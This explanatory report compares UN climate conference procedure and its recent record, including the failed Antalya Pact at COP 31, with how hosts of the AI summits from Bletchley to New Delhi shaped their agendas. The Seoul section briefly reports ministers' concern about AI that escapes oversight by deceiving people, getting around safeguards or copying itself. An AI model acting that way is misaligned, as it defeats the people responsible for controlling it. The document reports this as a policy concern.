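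Hindustan Times' *What next after COP31* (2026) notes that delegates at the June 2027 meeting can help prepare drafts, but only a COP can adopt a deal, and the next one is in Ethiopia that November. Still, negotiators who fail to agree in November have another official session about seven months later. The COP's rules also apply to the subsidiary bodies, so items they leave unfinished return to the agenda too.

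An eleven-member bureau helps the president and the secretariat between conferences. It consists of the president, seven vice-presidents, the chairs of the two subsidiary bodies and a rapporteur. Each of the five UN regional groups has two seats, and small island states have one. The members stay in office until the next conference elects their successors, so someone is still in charge if the conference is delayed.

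### When hosts dropped out

The default venue was used as early as COP 2, which took place in Geneva in July 1996 under Rule 3, according to the UNFCCC's provisional agenda for the session. The secretariat was still based in Geneva then and moved to Bonn soon afterwards.

Fiji's presidency of COP 23, held in Bonn in 2017, allowed a small country to lead the negotiations without building a conference centre.

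COP 25 lost two hosts. Brazil withdrew its offer in November 2018, and Chile took over. On 30 October 2019, less than five weeks before the opening, Chile's president announced that the country could not host the conference because of mass protests. Spain offered Madrid, the bureau accepted, and the conference opened on the planned date of 2 December with a Chilean minister presiding. Spain's willingness mattered a great deal, since no rule could have provided a suitable hall in a month. But the secretariat could take the agenda, the documents and the list of participants to Madrid, because they did not depend on the venue.

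The Covid-19 pandemic was a harder test. In April 2020 the bureau and the British hosts postponed COP 26 in Glasgow, which took place in November 2021. Under the rules, only the COP can decide to skip a year, but it could not meet to do so. No COP took place in 2020, and Chile kept the presidency for almost two years.

Negotiators had failed in Madrid to finish the rules for international carbon trading, and the conference's postponement made them wait another year to try again. But the 2020 date for new or updated NDCs did not move. The UK submitted its 68% target in December 2020, and the secretariat published a first synthesis in February 2021, nine months before the delegates met.

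India had offered to host COP 33 in 2028, but its foreign ministry confirmed in April 2026 that it had withdrawn the bid, according to Free Malaysia Today's *India withdraws its bid to host UN climate talks in 2028* (2026). India gave no official reason. Mongabay-India's *India opts out of hosting COP33 indicating shift in climate priorities* (2026) noted that the host would face added pressure to push for stronger action because the second stocktake is due that year. A government can avoid that pressure by declining to host, but the stocktake is still due in 2028 whichever country presides.

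### What a presidency can and cannot change

The rules give the president "complete control of the proceedings" and, in the same article, place the president under the authority of the COP. A majority of the parties present and voting can overturn a ruling on a point of order.

Within those limits, a presidency has considerable influence over how the talks run. It decides whom to consult and when, and it can ask ministers from other countries to seek a compromise on a difficult subject. In the second week of COP 28, the Emirati presidency and the ministers it had appointed moved much of the negotiation on the stocktake into private meetings with individual delegations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 November* (2023). Countries can also divide the job, as at COP 31, where Turkey presided and Australia's Chris Bowen led the negotiations.

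A presidency can also put forward its own text. Before COP 30, Guilanpour observed that the conference would need to respond to the weakness of the new NDCs but that the agenda had no obvious place for the subject. Brazil made a place for it by presenting its main political text, the UNFCCC's *Global Mutirão* (2025), as a "Proposal by the President" under an item about the organisation of work, and governments adopted it.

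Such texts sometimes have lasting effects. In a 2021 piece for the environmental research institute IIED, a former co-chair of the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement recalled putting forward a draft decision with a fellow co-chair in Warsaw in 2013. The writer thinks NDCs would not have become a reality if the two had waited for the parties to ask for a text. The parties could still reject the draft, as they can any proposal from the chair.

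Presidencies have had much less success changing the pledge schedule. Guilanpour described repeated attempts since 2015 to use COP decisions to make countries update their NDCs outside the five-year cycle, and argued that failed or divisive attempts had damaged trust. A presidency can urge governments to do more or invite them to join voluntary coalitions outside the negotiations, but it cannot rewrite an NDC, excuse a country from reporting or cancel the next stocktake.

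A presidency's own priorities do not carry over automatically when its term ends. At COP 31, governments failed to agree on the presidency's cover decision, the overarching political text that Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calls a "pact". Chatterjee and Kung list three unfinished items that went forward under Rule 16, including guidance on the features of NDCs. The pact was not among them, so Ethiopia can decide whether to revive any of it.

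## How well has the climate cycle held up?

The Paris Agreement has completed one full pledge cycle, with mixed results. Most governments submit their pledges, but usually long after the deadline, and the latest round barely changed the outlook for global warming. The process has kept running despite the departure of the United States, a shortage of money, and the collapse of the main political text at COP 31 in Antalya in November 2026.

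### Do the pledges arrive?

Carbon Brief reported at the time that 13 of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted a new NDC by the deadline of 10 February 2025. One was the United States, which was already withdrawing from the agreement. The Biden administration had submitted a target for 2035 a month before President Trump took office.

| Date | Parties with a new NDC | Share of all parties |
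|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 13 | 7% |
| End of September 2025 (cut-off for the synthesis report) | 64 | 33% |
| 10 November 2025 (COP 30 opens) | 113 | 58% |
| Around the end of 2025 | 131 | 67% |
| 9 November 2026 (COP 31 opens) | 163 | 84% |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | 86% |

The European Union agreed on its plan only days before COP 30 opened, almost nine months late. The plan covers the EU and its 27 members, so it accounts for 28 of the 49 parties added between the end of September and the start of the conference. Guilanpour and Kinley (2026) note in *After COP30, What's Next for the UNFCCC?* that three G20 members arrived in Belém with no new plan.

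The delays made the secretariat's synthesis less useful. Its October 2025 report covered about 30% of global emissions. By the conference's opening day, the secretariat had plans covering 69% and issued an update, according to the UNFCCC's *UN Climate Change Quarterly Update*. Governments therefore had a reasonably complete total only as the conference began, too late to use in preparing their positions.

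In November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, nearly 30 countries had still not submitted a plan. The figures for that month come from two drafts of the COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a text that governments later rejected in Antalya.

Progress reports have arrived late too. Guilanpour and Kinley count 114 countries that missed the first deadline, at the end of 2024, although the poorest countries and small island states were free to report later. By November 2026 the secretariat had received 140 first reports and experts had reviewed 112 of them, according to the later draft from the COP31 Presidency. Eighty parties had reached the stage where other governments question them about their progress.

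Guilanpour and Kinley, who was once the secretariat's deputy head, see "little to no political cost" in missing these deadlines. They describe the questioning of governments as a minor technical event that the press ignores. The permanent secretariat kept the lists and the compliance committee sent reminders, but these put little pressure on a government that has little or nothing to lose by filing late.

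Still, six out of seven parties eventually submitted a plan, even though there was no penalty for not doing so. A 2035 target submitted in late 2026 can guide eight or nine years of policy, so lateness probably harms the review more than the climate.

### Have the pledges become stronger?

Supporters of the Paris Agreement usually point to projected warming. According to C2ES, the projected rise by the end of the century was 3.7–4.8°C before the agreement and is now 2.6–2.8°C. Simon Stiell, who heads the secretariat, similarly argued in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) that the world would be heading for well over 4°C without UN climate cooperation, compared with about 2.6°C if countries carry out all their current pledges.

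The ranges in these comparisons rest on different assumptions. The older range assumes that governments adopt no further climate policies, while the newer one assumes that they continue today's policies or keep today's promises. Part of the difference would have appeared without any treaty, because some governments would have acted anyway.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment of government policies and targets, finds that progress has stalled for five years, the length of one pledge cycle.

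| What governments do | Projected warming in 2100 | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.7°C | Up from 2.6°C in 2021–2024 |
| Meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | None |
| Also meet binding long-term targets | 2.1°C | Down from 2.2°C in 2025 |
| Meet every target they have announced, including net zero | 1.9°C | None |

Only the second row tests the cycle, because the 2035 targets were the first that governments set after a global stocktake, which had found their collective effort too small. Most of the plans in the 2025 synthesis cited the stocktake as an influence, but the projection based on those targets did not change.

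The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly estimate of the emissions gap, the difference between the emissions that the pledges imply and the level that would meet the Paris temperature goals. The 2026 edition puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary. If countries fully carried out their new NDCs, emissions would fall by 11–15% by 2035, but UNEP's benchmark requires a fall of 45%. That leaves a gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035, or 6 billion if the aim is only to stay below 2°C.

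The gap would have been wider, at 25 billion tonnes, if UNEP had kept its old benchmark, which assumed that steep cuts began in 2020 and kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. UNEP now considers that impossible. The new benchmark starts from 2025 and lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C before it returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Anyone who compares this year's gap with last year's could mistake the change of benchmark for progress. Every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

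Other official estimates differ. A UN report of 27 October 2026 found that the latest pledges would cut emissions by only 6% by 2035, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Such percentages depend on the base year, which countries analysts include, and how they treat pledges conditional on foreign aid. All the estimates fall far short of the cuts that the temperature goals require.

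On a rough comparison, later rounds of pledges have added little for the near term. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, their decision put 2030 emissions at 55 billion tonnes under the first pledges. UNEP expects the new NDCs to reduce emissions by 5–8% between 2025 and 2030, which would bring them to about 54 or 55 billion tonnes. The match is only approximate because data and accounting methods have changed since 2015.

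### How much of the improvement is due to the process?

Clean energy has become much cheaper, which explains some of the fall in projected warming. Ten years ago solar power supplied 1% of the world's electricity. Guterres (2026) told the leaders in Antalya that in 2025 it met nearly three-quarters of the growth in demand (*Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*). Over the same decade, electric cars went from one in a hundred cars sold to almost one in three.

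UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. This weakens Stiell's comparison, because he uses an old projection to describe the world without UN cooperation. If forecasters underestimated solar power, that projection was too high regardless of what diplomats did in Paris.

Governments also have reasons of their own to change their energy supply. Guterres pointed out that three-quarters of humanity live in countries that import fossil fuels, and recent conflicts have made those imports expensive and insecure. A government might build wind farms to avoid the next price shock, reduce air pollution or create factory jobs, and then list the wind farms in its NDC.

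On the other hand, subsidies and targets created much of the early demand that made solar panels cheap, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. An international goal may have helped ministers defend such policies at home and persuaded investors that they would last. Nobody can know exactly how much the Paris Agreement contributed, because there is no comparable decade without it. At most, the record supports the claim that the process helped spread policies and expectations while the technology was improving quickly. It gives no sign that the first stocktake led governments to promise much more than they otherwise would have.

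### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement's notice rules delayed it until November 2020. President Biden rejoined the following February, so the country was out for less than four months. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. COP 30, which fell within the notice period, was the first such meeting since 1992 without an American delegation, according to Guilanpour and Kinley. More than 190 other countries attended and adopted 56 decisions by consensus.

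In January 2026 the Trump administration went further and announced that it would leave the UNFCCC. Under Article 25 of the convention, a withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States will remain a party until at least January 2027. This exit would be harder to reverse, because only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. The United States would have to rejoin the convention before it could rejoin the Paris Agreement, and American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would need a new Senate vote.

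The climate cycle continued after the withdrawals. Other governments kept submitting plans, the secretariat kept adding them up, and the second stocktake is still due in 2028. But the United States, the largest historical emitter, now has no obligation to pledge or report under the Paris Agreement, and the permanent secretariat cannot change that. Other governments have not made up for the loss. Climate Action Tracker attributes the five-year stall to positive and negative steps that cancel each other out.

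### Who pays when a large contributor stops?

The American share of the secretariat's core budget is roughly €18 million for 2026–2027. Bloomberg Philanthropies has promised to cover it, and also provided funding during part of Trump's first term.

Late payments had caused trouble even before the second withdrawal. In 2024 the secretariat dropped its regional climate weeks, conferences held between COPs, because it lacked the money. It brought them back in 2025 in a cheaper format that groups them with meetings it has to hold anyway. The two in 2026 took place in Yeosu, South Korea, and in Baku.

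So far the shortages have mostly affected events that no treaty requires. The secretariat still runs the registry, the reviews and the yearly conference. But it relies mainly on a private foundation to protect it against the loss of its largest contributor, and the foundation has no treaty obligation to pay and could stop at any time. Once the United States leaves the convention, governments will have to divide its share among themselves, keep relying on donors, or reduce the secretariat's work. Guilanpour and Kinley already cite the "serious budget shortfalls" as one reason to hold fewer conferences.

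### The collapse of the Antalya Pact

COP 31 strained the process in a different way, because the governments still in it could not agree. There were signs of this by June, when negotiators at the Bonn session failed to settle many subjects and diplomats complained of weakened trust, according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026).

Delegates in Antalya had 165 items to deal with under earlier decisions. Stiell (2026), in *These are crucial days ahead for climate cooperation*, recalled that the Turkish and Australian leaders of the conference had also announced, at a meeting in Fiji beforehand, that they would seek a cover decision. They called it the Antalya Pact, and no earlier decision required it.

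The final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and called for deep and rapid cuts in emissions. It also set a goal of raising electricity's share of consumers' energy use to 35% by 2035 (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). It did not mention the transition away from fossil fuels that governments endorsed in Dubai in 2023.

Chatterjee and Kung, who write for Third World Network from the developing countries' side and rely partly on unnamed sources, describe the conference's last night. On the evening of 21 November, a day after the conference should have ended, the EU and some small island states and poor countries told the presidency in a meeting that they would reject any outcome without a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels, a voluntary initiative Brazil had started as president of COP 30. Negotiators from several other groups, including the Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing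 Countries (a bloc for which India spoke at the closing session), then asked the presidency to leave out anything that lacked consensus. Some said they would block a text that included voluntary initiatives.

The presidency released its final text in the early hours of 22 November, and the closing session began that afternoon. Many delegates had already left, and the organisers feared that too few would remain to take decisions. According to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026), at least 32 countries rejected the pact, including the EU's members, the UK and several countries highly vulnerable to climate change. COP 31 ended two days late and was the longest COP ever held.

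### Who was to blame?

Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU. They say it threatened to walk out, pressured a developing country in a "threatening tone", and claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap. They counter that groups that include more than 100 developing countries did not support it. Many of those countries were prepared to accept the pact even though it offered them little money. Chatterjee and Kung think the pact already favoured the EU's priorities.

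The EU objected that the text was too weak to advance the fight against global warming, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026). The Marshall Islands, Panama and Vanuatu also objected in the closing session, Pardikar (2026) reports in *Counterpoint*. Their objections make it hard to describe the dispute simply as rich countries against poor ones.

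But Pardikar also criticises the EU, which she says obstructed talks on finance and on help for workers and communities that depend on fossil fuels. Among the commentators Carbon Brief surveyed, some blamed oil-producing countries and others blamed Europe's reluctance to pay. According to Carbon Brief's own analysis of the outcome, many developing countries criticised the failure to settle a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to a warmer climate.

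Both sides agree that one group of countries would not accept a text that did not mention fossil fuels, and another would not accept a text with the roadmap in it. More skilful chairing might have revealed this earlier, but it could not have produced a text that both groups would accept. One negotiator suggested that the presidency issue a declaration in its own name, which would have needed nobody else's consent, but the presidency had staked its reputation on a formal decision. An editorial in The Hindu, which Carbon Brief quotes, complained that the presidency had pushed for a cover text early on, when such texts usually emerge at the end as a synthesis of the talks.

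### What governments did and did not adopt

News reports that COP 31 ended with no agreement were wrong. Governments took a series of decisions on the items they were required to address:

- They extended a work programme on a just transition (the support for workers and communities just mentioned) for three years and agreed to set up a related mechanism in phases.
- They moved forward on measuring progress in adaptation and created a platform to help the least developed countries carry out their adaptation plans.
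- They agreed that the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, would serve only the Paris Agreement.
- They adopted decisions on climate finance and on technology.

Carbon Brief calls several of these results limited or procedural, and Chatterjee and Kung call them weak.

The failures were on matters more central to the pledge cycle. Governments could not agree on the work programme meant to speed up emission cuts this decade, or on guidance about the features of NDCs. Both items moved to the next session under the carry-over rule, as did the old dispute over how the COP takes decisions.

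Governments could use the guidance on features to make the pledges easier to compare, for instance by asking every country for a target that covers its whole economy. They had already put the subject off in Katowice in 2018 and in Baku in 2024. They will have three more regular conferences, in 2027, 2028 and 2029, before the next NDCs are due in early 2030.

The pact's failure changed none of the dates in the cycle. The draft would have commended the 167 parties with new NDCs, urged the others to submit theirs, and invited all parties to submit their next progress reports on time. Those reports are still due on 31 December 2026.

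### A process that survives, or a deadlock that does?

Some observers think Antalya showed how much the process can withstand. Pardikar argues that the talks did not collapse. She says that conferences began adopting cover decisions at COP 26 in 2021, and that these hastily negotiated texts carry less weight than decisions on the formal agenda and have no monitoring mechanism. COP 31 was the first conference to reject one. She considers Copenhagen a much worse failure because governments left without any formal agreement.

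Gareth Redmond-King (2026), of the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, adds that the Dubai commitment on fossil fuels still stands, whether or not later conferences repeat it. A permanent record makes this possible. Without one, a commitment missing from the latest text might lapse.

There is also a case for refusing a weak text, because cover decisions lose their value if governments will sign anything to avoid going home without one. The Straits Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on the collapse of COP31?* (2026) reports that some people saw something slightly positive in such a refusal.

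On a less flattering view of the same facts, the consensus practice that protects the calendar also protects any government that opposes stronger rules. Such a government can prevent a decision without winning the argument about NDC features, and the item returns a year later with the same opponents. The conferences go on, officials publish more documents, and ministers can say that work is under way. Exhausted negotiators in Antalya were themselves questioning the future of the process.

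Past cases suggest that the carry-over rule helps when parties want an agreement but have run out of time, and does little when one side prefers no agreement. Negotiators failed to finish the rules on international carbon trading in Madrid in 2019, adopted most of them in Glasgow in 2021, and completed the guidance in Baku in 2024. Enough countries wanted to trade that more time led to a settlement. The dispute over decision-making has been on the agenda since 2013 without result, because some governments are content with the present arrangement.

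### Can new procedures repair the politics?

Guilanpour and Kinley gave a sceptical answer in a paper for C2ES eight months before Antalya. They argued that the Paris Agreement is fully operational but national action is missing, and that "tinkering" with the process will not close the gap unless the underlying politics change. They point to rising defence budgets and falling aid. Rich countries are free to make that choice, but it shows what they consider urgent, and another vague decision on climate finance would only hide those priorities.

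They also warned against judging a COP by whether its text mentions fossil fuels. They wrote that positions in Belém were too entrenched for consensus on a roadmap, and that its supporters had to do the diplomatic work well before the next conference. Creating expectations that nobody could meet would damage the process, they argued, and the events in Antalya closely fit this warning.

Stiell announced his own reforms on 3 December 2026. The secretariat will work more systematically with the outgoing, current and incoming presidencies so that each conference builds on the previous one. It will try to influence each presidency's priorities and negotiating strategy more, talk to governments throughout the year, and warn them earlier of likely obstacles. It also plans to work harder to carry out existing commitments and track the results. Stiell named COP 32 in Ethiopia as the next test.

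Most of this requires no new treaty power, so the secretariat can begin at once. Stronger advice might dissuade a future host from making a conference's success depend on an optional text. But a presidency can ignore advice, and earlier warning of the split over fossil fuels would not have resolved it. The plan also doesn't change the practice of deciding by consensus, although Stiell offered to support any further changes that the parties agree on.

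Others want governments to vote. *UN Climate Chief Says Global Talks Need a Reset* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that independent experts called for new voting rules at the conferences. Eco-Business' *Climate summits need radical reform* proposes majority voting and a larger role for cities and businesses. Voting would stop a handful of countries from blocking a decision, but governments would first have to adopt the voting rule by consensus, which they have failed to do since 1995.

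A two-thirds voting rule might also disappoint its supporters. If every party had voted, defeating the Antalya Pact would have taken about 65 opposing votes, and at least 32 countries opposed it. If most of the others had voted in favour, the text, which left out fossil fuels, would have passed over the EU's objection. A roadmap would have needed about 130 votes, the number of supporters that the EU reportedly claimed and its opponents disputed. No vote could have raised any national target, because each government writes its own NDC.

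Guilanpour and Kinley would hold fewer conferences. They argue that a yearly gathering of ministers takes officials away from work at home and creates expectations of a breakthrough every time. They note that the UN biodiversity convention works well without a yearly COP, and they suggest spreading subjects over several years. Meeting less often probably wouldn't disrupt the pledge cycle, since neither progress reports nor NDCs are due every year. Small, vulnerable countries would lose the most, because the conference is their yearly chance to draw attention to their situation and ask for financial help. Countries would also have to wait longer to return to unfinished items.

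The president of COP 30 proposed keeping consensus for rules and general direction while coalitions of willing countries carried out projects without waiting for everyone else. Guilanpour and Kinley support this and point to Article 7.2(c) of the convention, under which two or more parties can ask the COP to help them coordinate their climate measures. They believe that nobody has ever used the article.

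Coalitions made progress in Antalya while the pact was failing. Around 80 countries signed up to the 35% electricity target, and at least 27 have made, or committed to making, plans to move away from fossil fuels, according to Redmond-King. The trouble started when the EU tried to bring the voluntary roadmap into a text that needed everyone's consent. Keeping such pledges out of consensus texts avoids a veto but leaves them outside the reporting duties that apply to NDCs. Stiell's answer is a rebuilt online portal that will track the actions of these coalitions and of cities and companies that make similar pledges.

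## How much can each AI summit host change?

The host of an AI summit can leave a subject out of the programme because the series has no rules of procedure, whereas the president of a climate conference needs other governments' agreement to remove one from the agenda. The summit host also chooses the date and the guests, drafts the declaration, and decides what to ask of companies and whether to review what they promised at the previous summit.

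Hosts have used this freedom widely. At the first summit, governments warned of catastrophic harm from AI, and at the fourth they adopted a declaration that does not contain the word "risk". But a host cannot make anyone sign, and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to do so in Paris in February 2025.

### What the host decides

When governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, they expected a second summit in South Korea within six months and a third in France in about a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023). The Seoul summit took place after nearly seven months, and the Paris summit fifteen months after Bletchley. New Delhi followed a year after Paris, and Geneva will follow sixteen months after New Delhi. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues thought that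 six to nine months might suit the pace of AI, but recognised that it is hard to assemble heads of government that often. When summits are a year or more apart, a company that makes a promise at one may release several new models before the next.

The date also affects who can come. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) point out in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that the New Delhi summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. China sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris, and the Lunar New Year may be one reason.

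Hosts have differed most over the guest list. Britain held a closed meeting for about 100 people. France invited about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 politicians, executives, researchers, campaigners and artists. India let in the public, and attendance estimates range from 300,000 to 600,000. Even so, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained during a panel that India had kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. The organisers had put her panel in a distant room, in the last session of the last day.

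The host's draft is largely settled before the leaders arrive. EU governments approved the Paris statement in writing on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised New Delhi draft dated six days before that summit began. The draft differs from the final text only in the list of endorsers and small corrections of language. Other governments may have influenced earlier drafts, but their leaders had little left to do in New Delhi except endorse the text or decline. Climate negotiators in Antalya, by contrast, were still arguing over their main text on the last night.

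Hosts also make requests of companies before the summit. The British government told Parliament that it had used the months before Bletchley to encourage leading developers to publish their safety policies. Later hosts made different requests.

| Summit | Participants | Themes | Endorsers of the government texts | Company pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | About 100 people | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Four major developers agree to testing before release |
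| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | About 30 governments | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 16 companies promise safety frameworks |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | Public interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | A coalition for sustainable AI |
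| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | 300,000–600,000 people; about 118 countries represented | Skills, social empowerment, trust, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, economic growth | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Usage data and testing in more languages |

The official list of endorsers of the New Delhi declaration now has 92 entries. News reports give lower totals because some governments endorsed it late. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined an initial 88 endorsers after the summit.

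Governments volunteer to host the next summit, usually for reasons of their own, and there is no set rota. Switzerland declared its interest in June 2025 and confirmed it in January 2026, leaving the final decision to the New Delhi summit. It wants to present itself as a centre of research and innovation, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025).

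### Severe risks at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain convened the first summit to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) followed that purpose closely. In it, governments including those of the United States and China warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and losing control of systems that do not act as people intend.

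They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies to deal with them. They expected to continue this work at "future international AI Safety Summits". No later host has used that name. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit, France the AI Action Summit, and India the AI Impact Summit.

In Seoul, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Britain was still co-host, however, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak led the leaders' session with President Yoon Suk Yeol, which took place online, according to The Korea Herald's *AI Seoul Summit adopts declaration on safe, innovative, inclusive AI*. Even with this wider agenda, ministers described severe risks more precisely than governments had at Bletchley.

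Their statement, which the Australian Department of Industry reproduces, identifies two dangerous kinds of capability. A model might substantially help terrorists or other non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying itself without permission.

Ministers then planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. This work was separate from the companies' promise to set their own thresholds, and could have given reviewers the common standard that the companies' frameworks lack.

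China did not join either of the Seoul texts, so keeping the same subject did not guarantee that earlier members would join again, even with the original host still involved.

### Paris moves safety to the margins

France co-chaired its summit with India and divided the programme into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and the global governance of AI. The safety work from Bletchley and Seoul became part of the trust track. The organisers added two science days, a cultural weekend and dozens of side events around the two official days.

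Companies at the Seoul summit had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, so Paris was the natural place to examine them. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that participating organisations instead hurriedly arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city. Participants discussed the new International AI Safety Report, the scientific review launched at Bletchley, in a back room. The commentary also reports that a speaker told delegates in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity) as science fiction.

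Ó hÉigeartaigh writes as a critic who wanted the series to continue Bletchley's work, but safety has a similarly small place in the statement that governments adopted, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). In one short paragraph, they praised the first two summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risks they specifically promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as the spread of false material. They did not mention catastrophic harm, dangerous capabilities, or the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. They named several other events for follow-up, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference, but not the next summit in their own series.

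On the second day, US Vice President J. D. Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. He criticised countries that wanted to impose burdensome regulation and offered the United States as the preferred partner for those wanting to develop AI faster.

The United States and the United Kingdom then refused to sign, apparently for different reasons. The British government complained that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. The American reasons are less certain, but Ó hÉigeartaigh reports wide speculation that the Trump administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. The Times had reported during the summit that American officials wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final text does not mention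 existential risk, but it covers energy use and several UN initiatives. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of signatories.

France, as host, was responsible for at least part of the change of subject. It had designed its five tracks before President Trump took office, and it did not need American permission to give the safety frameworks a room in the main venue. American pressure may well have affected the wording.

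### Why the French organisers wanted a wider agenda

The organisers had serious reasons for broadening the summit. In the statement, they and the other signatories argued that countries without their own AI industry needed help building one, and that a few companies should not dominate the market. They launched a platform to support "public interest AI", meaning shared tools, data and technical assistance for projects that serve the public. They also planned a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs.

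According to the statement, no earlier summit had discussed energy, although data centres use large amounts of electricity. Governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

France and India had spent seven months preparing the governance discussion through a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Its chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that they had deliberately taken a "broad lens", from technical standards and safety frameworks to ethical guidelines. In his Paris speech, published by the United Nations, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported a similar approach and warned of a world divided into AI "haves" and "have-nots", with most developing countries "left out in the cold".

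Critics could accept all this and still object to discussing it at France's summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that governments were already working on the wider social questions at the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the G20, while the Bletchley summit had dealt with extreme risks that those bodies largely left aside. Dennis and colleagues knew of no other international forum devoted exclusively to the safety of advanced AI. If France dropped the subject, governments had no obvious place to keep discussing it.

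A developing country could reply that the other forums don't bring government representatives together with the heads of the leading AI companies. Dennis and colleagues attribute the AI summits' influence to that combination. A minister who wants affordable computing power or a model that works in Swahili has as much reason to meet those executives as an official who worries about biological weapons.

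### New Delhi leaves out frontier AI

India went further in the direction it had set with France in Paris. It organised the summit around seven themes, called *chakras*, and used it to promote AI in fields such as health care, finance and agriculture. Delegates talked a lot about "AI sovereignty" but meant different things by it. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, India wanted to build its own technology, France wanted independence from the dominant foreign companies, and the United States wanted other countries to run American technology under local control.

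The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention frontier AI, the earlier summits or the next one. Its nearest equivalent to Bletchley's warning is a section called "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, governments agreed that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI remains important, and they supported voluntary, industry-led measures. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can use.

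The wording shows how far the subject had moved. "Risk" or "risks" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement, and nowhere in the New Delhi Declaration. "Safe" and "safety" are also gone from the New Delhi text.

The addition of new endorsers cannot explain the difference between the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. Of Bletchley's 29 endorsers, all but Nigeria and Turkey also endorsed New Delhi's text, which left out the possibility of catastrophic harm that they had affirmed at Bletchley. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since a government may endorse a harmless declaration out of courtesy to the host and pursue the subject elsewhere. But the Bletchley agenda could drop out without any of them having to argue against it.

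People at the summit were still concerned about severe risks. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, and several organisations held discussions on safety and testing. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and called for an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reports that Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that people had discussed these dangers in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but that the dangers "didn't make it to the official outcome".

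India had other measures of success, including investment. Its electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected AI and related technology to attract more than $200 billion over the next two years. In Paris, President Macron had announced €109 billion of private investment in France. Some policymakers thought the New Delhi summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. A careful review of another country's summit pledges would give a host government very little to show voters compared with announcements on this scale.

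### The New Delhi company pledges

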